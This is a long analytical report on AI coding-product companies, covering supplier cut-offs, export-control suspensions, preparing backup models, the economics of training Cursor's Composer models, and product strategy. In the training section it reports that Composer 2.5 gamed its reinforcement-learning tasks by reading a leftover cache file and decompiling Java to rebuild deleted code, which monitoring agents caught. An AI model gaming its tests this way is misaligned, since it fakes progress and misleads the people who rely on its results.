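| Technical work | Progress by both teams made the agreement possible | What they built |
| Money | Nothing | Prices, minimum spending and any other payment |
| Ending the agreement | Nothing | Its length, the notice period and any new change-of-control clause |

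Cursor announced on X that it carried the entire GPT-6 family, and OpenAI made the other announcements in the first three rows, as Constantin reported. Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that neither company had disclosed the financial terms.

The agreement gives some support to OpenAI's stated reason. SpaceX still owned Cursor in December and still competed with OpenAI, so if OpenAI had only wanted to remove a rival to Codex, new protections would not have resolved the dispute. But OpenAI may also have got better prices or a larger commitment, and outsiders cannot tell how much those mattered without seeing the financial terms.

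### The export-control order of June 2026

A supplier can also withdraw a model without wanting to. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with some of them lifted, to a smaller group. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not provided detailed written support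 for its position. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind every request. When a coding tool sends a request, the API key normally identifies the tool's account, not the developer using the tool. A product company with only American staff and customers therefore lost access to the models along with everyone else.

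Customers protested quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that on 14 June more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and some were using it to look for flaws in software.

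*This Week in AI* (ZyVOP, 2026) reported that both models were still offline after six days. Fable 5 was back no later than July, when it accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models among business customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 was therefore offline for at least six days and less than seven weeks. The spending figures don't show whether the government withdrew its order or Anthropic satisfied it, and they don't include a separate figure for Mythos 5.

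Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so customers could switch models without changing supplier. In July it accounted for 28% of the same spending, the largest share of any Anthropic model. Some customers may have moved to it in June and stayed, but Willison thought Fable had a smaller share because of its price.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Stated reason | Notice | Use affected | Substitutes | Outcome |
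|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Reports of a purchase by OpenAI | Anthropic would be supplying OpenAI; scarce computing power | Under a week | Nearly all direct supply of Claude 3.x | Other hosts, own keys, Gemini | Paying users got Claude Sonnet 4 on 16 July |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI's use of the Claude API | Benchmarking | Not reported | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI's models | Anthropic revoked access |
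| xAI, January 2026 | Use of Claude by a rival's staff | Not reported | Apparently none | xAI's own engineers | xAI's models | xAI put more effort into its own coding models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US export-control order | Possible way around safeguards | None | Every customer of both models | Opus 4.8 and other suppliers' models | Fable 5 back by July |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX | Distrust of the buyer; accountability for Astra | 76 days, but none for new models | About 5% of traffic | Claude, Gemini, Grok, Composer, own keys | New agreement on 2 December |

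The most useful substitute differed each time. Windsurf needed the same model from another host, or a comparable one from another provider. In June 2026, another host was not a reliable substitute because Anthropic had disabled the models themselves, but an older Claude model worked. A company that prepares only one kind of substitute may not be ready for a different kind of cut.

Own-key access continued through both disputes over a purchase, so it is a useful stopgap for customers who can't work without a particular model. It is a poor permanent solution because, according to IDC, own keys don't replace the billing, routing and choice of models that Cursor manages for its customers. A business with 300 developers might have to issue and secure 300 keys, or share a few that are harder to control.

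The length of notice seems to have mattered as much as having substitute models. Windsurf had to ration Claude within days, while Cursor and OpenAI had time to negotiate before anyone lost access to an existing model.

### Getting a second model ready

The three-person company from the contract example illustrates the cost of preparing. It sells an agent that repairs failing software tests and has 2,000 subscribers at $40 a month. Each month it spends $44,000 on Claude and has $6,000 left after all its costs. Suppose a week of an employee's work costs the company $2,000, and a typical repair uses as many tokens as the checkout repair described earlier. Each repair then costs $0.88 on Claude Opus 5.5, so the company pays for 50,000 repairs a month.

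| Step | Cost to this company | Case that shows its worth |
|---|---|---|
| Test a second model on real tasks | About $2,300, then less for each new model | Windsurf, which could recommend Gemini at once |
| Keep prompts and tools portable | About $4,000, plus upkeep | The export-control order |
| Reserve capacity | $6,600 a month if it stands idle; possibly a saving if used | Windsurf, which had other hosts but too little capacity |
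| Negotiate notice | A minimum commitment, perhaps | Cursor's 76 days against Windsurf's few |
| Rehearse the switch | About $800 each time | A Claude outage in Cursor in August 2026 |

#### Test on real tasks

The company should test the second model on jobs its customers have sent, where they allow this, because public benchmarks don't use its harness. It could save 200 past repair jobs with the project files as they were before each repair, run both models on each job, and check whether the tests pass. At the list prices given earlier, a repair costs about $0.48 on GPT-6 Sol, and running the 200 tasks on both models costs $272. Most of the total expense is the week someone spends collecting the tasks and writing the checks.

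Suppose Opus repairs 80% and Sol 70%.

```
Opus 5.5:  $0.88 / 0.80 = $1.10 per successful repair
GPT-6 Sol: $0.48 / 0.70 = $0.69 per successful repair
```

Sol is cheaper even counting its failures, but moving all the traffic to it would mean 5,000 more failed repairs a month, or 2.5 per subscriber. The company can decide in advance whether its customers would accept that for a month or it should offer them a discount.

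Two hundred tasks are barely enough for this comparison. If the two models' results were independent, chance could move the measured gap by about 8 percentage points either way. With 50 tasks, chance could move the gap by about 17 points, so a 10-point gap would mean very little. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the uncertainty somewhat, because some tasks are easy or hard for both.

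#### Keep prompts and tools portable

Each provider has its own format for messages, tool calls and cached text. The harness should store the conversation and tool definitions in its own format and translate them for whichever provider is in use. Instructions tailored to one model belong in a separate file for that model. If Claude becomes unavailable six steps into a repair, another model can continue from the stored history.

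Companies need to take the same care with model names. A product may call a model through an alias, such as a name that always points to the newest version, or through an old fallback rule. Greenberg Traurig advised companies affected by the June order to check their aliases, fallback rules and test systems for any that still pointed to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It was especially concerned about software that adopts the latest model automatically. A company whose alias pointed to the newest version could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it.

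Staying portable can also make a product worse. A feature that only one provider offers may improve the product, and a company that avoids all such features gives up quality every day to prepare for a rare event. A sensible compromise is to use the feature but make sure the product still works, perhaps more slowly, without it.

Companies do make large shifts between suppliers. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of several hundred engineers at Rippling, a maker of personnel software, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reports that OpenAI's models have since overtaken Anthropic's there, and connects the change with OpenAI's lower prices. This example shows that engineers will accept another supplier's models, but not how long a product company needs to adapt its harness, and Rippling had no deadline.

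#### Reserve capacity

A second supplier is of little use if its rate limits are too low. A repair of ten calls sends about a million tokens, most of them cached, so the company's 50,000 monthly repairs average nearly 1.2 million tokens a minute, and might reach three times that at busy times. An account opened for testing may not allow nearly that many. The company should ask the second supplier for higher limits before it needs them, especially since other customers may ask on the same day if a popular model disappears.

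Higher limits on shared machines don't guarantee capacity. Suppose the company reserves enough throughput for a quarter of its Claude use, which would cost $11,000 a month at list price. With the same discount as in the earlier reserved-capacity example, it pays $6,600. If the reservation goes unused, that is more than the company's $6,000 surplus. If ordinary traffic fills 80% of it, the reservation replaces $8,800 of tokens and saves the company $2,200.

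Small companies should reserve only capacity they expect to use every day. A reservation for Claude with a cloud company would have helped Windsurf, which kept its supply from other hosts. Such a reservation would not protect a company against an order that removes the model everywhere, or against a provider that also stops selling through cloud companies. Some spare capacity for another provider's model is safer, even if that model is slightly worse.

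#### Negotiate notice

Suppose the company needs 30 days to move properly to another model. With one week's notice, it faces 23 days of poor service. If it refunds half the subscription price for those days, it loses about $30,000, or five months' surplus. With Cursor's 76 days' notice, it would have more than six weeks to spare.

Companies in Europe still need to negotiate because, as Constantin explained, Europe's cloud switching rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. The contract should also cover new models separately, because a long notice period for existing models did not get Astra into Cursor. The notice period should be at least as long as the one the company owes its own customers. State of AI recommended that corporate buyers compare the two.

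A supplier may want a minimum commitment in return. If the company promised to spend $30,000 a month and its use of Claude later fell to $22,000, it would pay $8,000 a month for usage it didn't need. It should insist that the commitment ends if the supplier withdraws access, or it could owe money for a model it can no longer use. A company this small may get no concessions, and then the other steps matter more.

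#### Rehearse the switch

Ordinary outages are a good reason to rehearse for a loss of access, even if no supplier ever cuts the company off. On 5 August 2026, Anthropic's models ran poorly in Cursor for more than six and a half hours, according to Pingoru's *Investigating service degradation* (2026). The incident affected Cursor's editor, terminal program and cloud agents. It began just after 08:00 UTC and took up much of the working day in Europe.

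Four times a year, the company could send all its traffic to the second model, Sol, for half a day. Two employees would spend the day watching it, which would cost about $800. Around 830 repairs would run on Sol, and because it is the weaker model, about 83 more of them would fail than usual. The company would save a little on tokens because Sol is cheaper.

A rehearsal can expose problems that a test on saved tasks can't. The second supplier has no cached text for repairs already under way, so the first call for each repair costs far more. The company may also find that its rate limit is too low, that the new model mishandles a tool's output, or that only one employee knows how to make the switch. It should also practise switching back, since both Windsurf and the users of Fable 5 eventually regained access.

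#### Whether the preparation pays

The testing, the portability work and four rehearsals cost about $9,500 in the first year. If the only loss they would prevent is the $30,000 in refunds, they are worth the cost when the chance of a short-notice cut that year is above roughly one in three. That is a high threshold for a company that expects no dispute or sale.

If 200 subscribers left for good, on top of the refunds, the company would lose $18 a month from each after token costs, or $43,200 in total over a year. The threshold would then fall to about one in eight. The same preparation helps during outages and makes it easier to use cheaper models, so a company that expects to be sold, or whose supplier has launched a competing product, should prepare early.

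### The first days of a cut

The company first has to find everything that calls the affected model, including products it buys, because a vendor may keep sending requests to a model the company has stopped using. Greenberg Traurig raised this problem for the June order, under which continuing to use a model could have been unlawful as well as unreliable.

The company must check what it has promised customers before it moves their code to a new supplier. A bank may have approved Anthropic as a subprocessor but not OpenAI, or may require tests before any model changes. The company can avoid a delay by asking customers to approve both suppliers when they sign up. Otherwise, it may not be allowed to use a working substitute for its largest accounts.

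If capacity is short, the company has to decide who gets it. Windsurf gave priority to paying users, which protects revenue but discourages people who are still trying the product. A company that sells mainly to businesses might instead serve customers with guaranteed service levels first and delay overnight jobs. Agents working on long tasks should finish on the old model where possible, because switching models partway through costs more and may lose some of the work.

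Customers need to know which model they will lose, when, what will replace it, and whether their price will change. Greenberg Traurig also recommended keeping a record of when access stopped and which substitute the company used. The company can then use the record to explain any drop in quality and work out who is due a refund.

A company should keep talking with its supplier in the meantime. The day after the notice, Truell said publicly that the two teams were still talking, and Cursor kept offering OpenAI's existing models during the talks. But a company can't count on an extension, so it should finish moving its customers before the announced date and use any extra weeks to fix problems with the move.

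## Deciding whether to train a model of one's own

A second supplier protects a product company if it loses the first, but the company still pays API prices for every task. It can avoid those prices for some tasks by training its own model, but it then has to recover the training cost before a cheaper or better model comes out, which can happen quickly. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, and by September an OpenAI model scored slightly higher on Cursor's own benchmark at a lower price per task.

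### Four options

The costs in this table are rough estimates, and those in the last two rows are for models on the scale of Cursor's.

| Option | Cost | Time | What it frees the company from | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route requests among bought models | A few engineers' time | Weeks | Any single supplier | Several suppliers, which may all sell rival tools |
| Train small models for completion or code search | Tens of thousands of dollars to a few million | Months | Slow calls to a large model for simple, frequent work | A large model for everything else |
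| Post-train an open-weight model | Tens of millions of dollars | Two to six months per version | API prices and cuts in access, for ordinary tasks | Another company's base model, and rented chips |
| Train a large model from scratch | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Several months to over a year | The maker of the base model | A very large data centre |

Companies used to train small models mainly to save money, but speed is now the better reason. Code completion, which suggests the next few lines as a developer types, might run 500 times a day with 2,000 tokens of input and 50 of output each time. On Claude Haiku 5.5, that would cost about $2.25 a month per developer. But a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the developer has typed the line, and a small model trained only for completion can answer faster.

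Cognition similarly trained a small model, SWE-grep, that only searches code for the files relevant to a request. It runs several searches at once and passes the results to a larger model, which then has less text to process.

### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor released its first coding model, Composer 1, on 29 October 2025. In *Composer*, Willison (2025) found no way to call the model through an API, and Composer 2.5 is also available only through Cursor. Cursor therefore has to recover its training costs from its own customers.

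On 5 January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting and said the company had to build its own models, according to 鲍 in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. He told employees to cancel unnecessary meetings and be ready to work across teams. Cursor released Composer 2 in March and Composer 2.5 in May.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano gave a technical reason for a company to train its own model. He compared a model to a storage drive because its parameters can hold only so much. On this view, a company that needs only a coding model can give code the space that a general model needs for medicine or poetry.

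#### Choosing a base

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, so it costs much less to run than its size suggests. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor compared candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they tracked a program's changing state, and how efficiently they ran.

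#### Further training on code

Cursor first trained Kimi to predict the next token in a large body of text that was mostly code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage used passages of 256,000 tokens to prepare the model for long sessions. The final stage used example coding tasks.

To check that this extra training was worth the expense, Cursor tried it on a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder. It made three versions with different amounts of extra training, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code also received higher rewards after the reinforcement learning. Another company could run a similar trial before committing to a large model.

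#### Reinforcement learning

Next, Cursor had the model attempt each of a set of coding problems several times, scored the attempts, and adjusted the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely. An attempt's influence depends on how far its reward is from the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts pass and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25.

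Many training methods also divide this difference by the spread of rewards within the group (the standard deviation), but Cursor left that step out.

| Group of eight attempts | Attempt | Difference from average | Divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pass and six fail | A pass | +0.75 | +1.7 |
| All pass, but one loses 0.01 for untidy code | The untidy one | −0.009 | −2.6 |

With the division, one slightly untidy solution would influence the model more than a solved bug.

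Cursor also penalised effort, because developers don't want to wait ten minutes for a one-line change. The penalty is

```
C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]
```

where *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. If *k* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, going from 0 to 3 units of effort costs 2 points. Going from 15 to 24 also costs 2 points, although it is three times as much extra effort. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy tasks without giving up on hard ones.

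Long tasks can involve more text than Composer can take in at once, so it summarises its work and continues from the summary. The reward for the final result also applies to the summaries, which teaches the model what to keep.

Cursor watched for unwanted behaviors during training and sometimes added rewards to correct them. At one point the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used only the terminal and none of its other tools.

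#### Training inside the product

Cursor trained the model with the tools it would have in the product. For training, Cursor ran a separate copy of its servers and gave each attempt at a task its own virtual machine with a full development environment. Fireworks, the hosting company, ran the model for these attempts on machines in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the changes to the parameters, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

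The main advantage a product company like Cursor has over a model provider is that it can train its model for one harness, while a provider's model has to work in many. Cursor also has a record of what developers ask for, and it chose its training problems to match the most common requests.

#### Harder tasks for Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi base but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. To make one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working project while keeping everything else running. Composer then rebuilds the feature, and the project's existing tests show whether it succeeded.

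The model sometimes cheated. In one task it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents, but a smaller company might have mistaken the cheating for progress.

Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes in long attempts. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist but recovers and finishes the task, the final reward barely reflects the error. Cursor inserts a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to have similar probabilities without the hint. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with a hint, so Cursor needs no outputs from a supplier's model.

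### What the training achieved

CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark, which it draws from its engineers' coding sessions. The other two benchmarks in this table are public. Cursor published all the scores, which are percentages.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
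| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench but only 9 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. The second gain may be smaller still, because Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi on that test, almost the same as Composer 2's score.

Cursor argues that its benchmark, CursorBench, is more realistic than public ones. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Public tests also leak into training data. These are good reasons for a company to build a private test, but outsiders can't repeat the results, and a model trained in Cursor's harness has an advantage on the test.

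Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 63.2% on a newer version of CursorBench, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, which are better evidence, the model came third on an index of coding agents and second on both cost and time per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

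Amplifying puts the cost per task on that index at $0.07 for the standard version and $0.44 for the fast one. Both versions had the same score, and the fast one took seven minutes instead of nine. Cursor makes the fast version the default, so customers who don't change the setting pay about six times as much.

### What "over 85% its own work" measures

鲍 reported Cursor's claim that it had itself done over 85% of the work on Composer 2.5. On its product page, Cursor specifies that 85% of the model's computing went into additional training and reinforcement learning. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from Cursor. Before that training, Kimi already scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness, about four-fifths of Composer 2.5's score.

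The figure allows a rough estimate of what Cursor spent. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 and K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens in all. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token.

```
Moonshot's training:  6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations
Cursor's training:    6 × 10^24 × 85 / 15          ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations
Chip time:            3.3 × 10^25 / (4 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 23 million hours
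Cost at $2 an hour:   about $46 million
```

The speed and hourly price are assumptions for an Nvidia H100 chip. Cursor used newer chips, which may have cost less per operation, but reinforcement learning often leaves chips idle, which raises the cost. In a post on X, elie (2026) estimated that the same budget could have trained a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens, which implies about twice as much computing. The cost was therefore probably in the tens of millions of dollars, before salaries and failed experiments.

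### Cognition's SWE models

Cognition, which owns Windsurf, took a similar route but put more emphasis on speed. It released SWE-1.5 on the same day as Composer 1. Like Composer 2, SWE-1.5 combined an open-weight base, which Cognition did not name, with reinforcement learning in the company's own harness. The model ran on Cerebras chips at up to 950 tokens per second, many times faster than the Claude models of the time. Cognition reported a score a few points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's on SWE-Bench Pro, a public test.

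Windsurf's experience also shows that a company with its own model may still depend on another developer's. Windsurf released its first model, SWE-1, in May 2025, a few weeks before Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply of Claude. Windsurf still had to ration Claude because SWE-1 was not a good enough substitute for many customers.

### The models Cursor and SpaceX trained together

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit, using ten times as much computing power. At the rate assumed above, that would cost more than $500 million. Few product companies could pay for this, but SpaceX already owned the chips.

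The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers and agents work with code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Engineers specified practice problems, and large groups of agents built and tested the environments for them. Cursor estimated that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

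Cursor left its own benchmark out of the launch results because it had accidentally included a copy of its codebase in the training data. Results on other tests were mixed. Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists Grok 4.5 at 64.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 80.4%. Grok 4.5 beat both on an office automation test. It came fourth on Artificial Analysis' general index, 16 points above the previous Grok, so the partnership probably helped SpaceX at least as much as Cursor.

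Grok 4.6 followed in August. It completed 83% of the tasks in an independent test that month by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites. Claude Opus 5 completed 92%, and Moonshot's newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed 90%.

Grok 4.7 has a larger base model and was trained on problems that take many hours. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) keeps dated copies of Cursor's results on version 4.0 of the benchmark, which is harder than earlier versions.

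| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Date recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60.4% | $9.22 | 11 November |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 51.8% | $17.28 | 10 September |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, medium | 46.7% | $1.76 | 16 November |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 46.3% | $6.01 | 5 October |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 29.4% | $0.25 | 10 September |
| Composer 2.5 | 27.7% | $0.68 | 10 September |

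In October, Grok 4.7 was a good compromise between cost and quality. Six weeks later, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored about the same for less than a third of the price. Even a company with SpaceX's computing capacity can't count on keeping a price advantage for long.

### The break-even calculation

A model pays for itself if the company uses it for enough tasks before it becomes outdated.

```
tasks per month = training cost / (saving per task × months of useful life)
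                = $30,000,000 / ($0.30 × 6)
                ≈ 16.7 million
```

On each task, a company that uses its own model saves the price of the bought model minus the cost of running its own. If each developer gives the product ten tasks a day for 20 working days, the company needs about 83,000 developers who use its model for everything. Cursor has millions of users, so it could plausibly reach that number.

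A small company can rearrange the formula to find the most it should spend on its own model. The three-person company that repairs failing tests handles 50,000 repairs a month. If a model saved it $0.30 per repair, it would save $90,000 in six months, so it could afford at most a small model for one part of the job.

When the best models improve faster, the number of tasks rises, because customers want something better sooner and the models the company would otherwise buy become cheaper. The last column below is based on an assumed saving that starts at $0.30 and falls steadily to zero, averaging $0.15.

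| Months of useful life | Tasks a month if the saving stays at $0.30 | Tasks a month if the saving falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3 million | 16.7 million |
| 6 | 16.7 million | 33.3 million |
| 3 | 33.3 million | 66.7 million |

The price advantage of a company's own model can disappear within months. In July, Cursor listed its Composer 2.5 at 56.1% on CursorBench 3.2 and $0.44 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same score at its medium setting but cost $2.81, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 56.8% and cost $0.82. By September, on the harder version 4.0, Luna was cheaper than Composer.

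| Model that Composer 2.5 replaces | Saving per task | Tasks a month to recover $30 million in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | $2.37 | 2.1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July | $0.38 | 13.2 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, September | −$0.43 | No number is enough |

These figures use Composer's list price, which is more than Cursor pays to run it. If Cursor's real cost were a third of the list price, it would still save about two cents per task in September's comparison, but it would need more than 200 million tasks a month.

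A company should also subtract the cost of extra failures. Suppose its own model fails on 5 more tasks in every 100 than the model it would buy, and each failed task is retried on an expensive model for $2. The saving per task drops from $0.30 to $0.20, and the number of tasks needed to break even rises to 25 million.

The formula leaves out some benefits. Composer 2.5 reused Composer 2's base and much of its training system, so a second version should cost less than a first. If half of the $30 million also served the next model, the company would need only 8.3 million tasks a month. Having its own model also helps a company negotiate prices with its supplier, because it could more believably leave.

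### The lag behind the best models

*CursorBench 3.1 (With Fable 5)*, by davidgomes, shows that three weeks after Composer 2.5 came out, Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on the benchmark, compared with Composer's 63.2%. On version 4.0 of the benchmark, the gap between Composer and the best model grew from 24 points in September to 33 by mid-November, because other models improved while Composer stayed the same.

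Many tasks don't need the best model, but customers may choose a product for how it handles the ones that do. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cursor's team judged Fable 5 ready for the hardest 1% of problems. Anthropic published this customer story to sell its model, but Cursor's own benchmark supports the team's judgment.

Cursor has therefore kept buying models. When SpaceX renamed Cursor, it also added models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models to its terminal tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Most product companies can likewise use their own model to handle ordinary work cheaply, but they will still need a supplier for the rest.

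### Dependence on Chinese open-weight models

With Composer, Cursor no longer needs American suppliers for some of its work, but it now depends on Moonshot's base model. Moonshot can't withdraw that model, but it could stop publishing new ones. To keep up, a company that post-trains open-weight models has to start again periodically from a newer base, so it needs someone to keep releasing them. In July, Moonshot's unmodified Kimi K3 outscored Composer 2.5 on Cursor's own benchmark, with 60.8%, though it cost $2.70 per task, about six times as much as Composer 2.5.

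The political risk may come sooner. If a government barred Chinese models from its contractors' software, those contractors could no longer use a model built on Kimi, even if it worked well and the licence allowed it.

The main security risk in building on Moonshot's model is that its parameters could contain weaknesses or biases that are hard to find and that Cursor's extra training may not remove. Moonshot doesn't receive customers' code when Fireworks runs the model, because requests go to Fireworks. A company that sells to government contractors should therefore keep its training data, tests and practice environments separate from any one base model. It could then repeat the training on another model, though it would have to pay for most of the computing again.

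The models that Cursor trained with SpaceX offer a way out of this dependence, but they make Cursor dependent on SpaceX's chips instead. That matters less now that SpaceX owns Cursor. An independent company would need another source of base models, such as an American or European developer that publishes its weights.

### Licences, disclosure and bought outputs

Open-weight models come with licence conditions. Moonshot's standard licence requires a product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. Cursor was earning about $2 billion a year by February 2026, or about $167 million a month, so that licence would have required it to display the name.

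Outsiders reported that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 before Cursor's technical report named the base model. Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 20 March. That largely settled the licence question, but customers had still learned the model's origin from others. Some of them have rules about Chinese software, so a company should name its base model on the day of release.

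The standard contracts also limit what a company can train on, since most providers ban using their outputs to build competing models. A product company's most valuable data contains many such outputs. For example, when a programmer corrects an edit that Claude proposed, the record includes both the correction and Claude's text.

The Cursor data used to train Grok 4.5 included interactions between developers and agents, and many of those agents presumably ran on Claude or GPT. Cursor didn't say in its launch post whether it removed the text those models wrote. A company that plans to train its own model should record from the start which model produced each piece of text, because it may be impossible to separate the text by model later. If it leaves out text from other companies' models, it can still train on what developers wrote and on whether the tests passed, provided its customers have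 agreed.

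## Changing a coding product as models improve

Many features in a coding product make up for current models' weaknesses, so a better model can leave the company maintaining software that no longer helps. Cursor has faced this several times since 2023. In early 2026 it decided that the editor that made it famous should no longer be the centre of the product.

### Four forms of coding product

| Form | What the developer does | Model ability it needs | What it made less valuable |
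|---|---|---|---|
| Completion in the editor | Types code and accepts suggestions | Predicting the next lines almost instantly | Stored code templates and looking up syntax |
| Chat with edits | Picks the relevant files and describes a change | Following instructions and rewriting existing code accurately | Copying code between a chat window and the editor |
| One agent | Describes a problem and supervises | Choosing tools, reading results and recovering from errors | Picking files by hand, and much of completion |
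| Many unattended agents | Assigns tasks and reviews the results | Working for a long time without losing track, and testing its own work | An editor designed for one person changing one file |

How a developer fixes the checkout page that charges tax twice depends on the product. With completion, the developer finds the tax function and starts typing the correction, and the editor finishes the line. With chat, the developer selects the function, asks for tax to apply once, and accepts or rejects the edit. An agent finds the function itself and runs the tests. With many agents, a customer's error report could start one of them overnight while others work on different bugs. In the morning the developer would read that agent's *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before adding them to the main code.

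Cursor began with code completion in March 2023. In *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026), its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company built its own editor because it needed to edit anything on the screen and guide developers from one change to the next. An agent that changes files directly doesn't need that control over the screen. Cursor added agents in 2024, but in March 2025 it had about 2.5 users of Tab, its completion feature, for every agent user. By early 2026, agent users outnumbered Tab users two to one, according to daily.dev's summary of a post by Truell.

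Older forms of a coding product stay in use after a new one takes over. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, told Fortune in March 2026 that 95% of users were agent users. If both figures describe the same people, nearly half of Cursor's users still used Tab, its code completion feature. The company had to keep maintaining completion even though it was no longer the main reason to buy Cursor.

### Cursor's change of direction in early 2026

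Forbes described the change in an article on 5 March 2026, which a customer quoted at length in the Cursor forum thread *The future of Cursor is becoming claude code?*. At an all-hands meeting, apparently the urgent one Truell called in January, leaders warned staff that the coming months would be turbulent and that the company might scrap projects and change priorities. They made "Build the best coding model" the new top priority, labelled "P0 #1".

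Cursor had started from the idea that people and AI would refine code together in an editor. If a model could do the work alone, customers might not need the editor. Schulz put it to Garfinkle this way: "The IDE isn't the right form factor anymore" when developers can produce ten times more code. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an editor with tools for building and testing software.)

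Besides its own model, Composer, the company built Cursor 3, a new interface for directing agents. Truell and Asif wrote in *Meet the new Cursor* that engineers were still micromanaging individual agents and jumping between terminals, tools and windows. Cursor 3 puts that work in one place. The company also built a way to manage hundreds of agents working together, which staff called "grind mode", and expanded into software for the steps after an agent finishes. Sacra lists a test version of two always-on security agents and an agreement to buy Graphite, a code-review platform.

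Cursor also turned towards large customers, whose contracts tend to be steadier than individual subscriptions. According to the Forbes article, large enterprises brought in 13.6% of its annualised revenue in November 2025, and businesses of all sizes brought in about 60% by March. The second figure includes small teams, so comparing the two doesn't show how fast enterprise sales grew.

The customer who started the forum thread had been a loyal supporter, but wrote that if Cursor was no longer a collaborative editor, it made sense to get used to Claude Code and review changes in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Losing customers this way was a serious risk for Cursor, because its editor was hard to copy and slow to switch away from, while a list of running agents looks much the same in every product. But customers would still have wanted agents if Cursor had kept the editor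 at the centre, and some were already leaving over price.

Cursor's revenue shows no sign that the change drove customers away. Amplifying's *Claude Code vs Cursor* later listed the company's annualised revenue at $4 billion, about twice what it had been in February. But Cursor raised prices for some large customers in the same period, so part of the growth may have come from higher bills.

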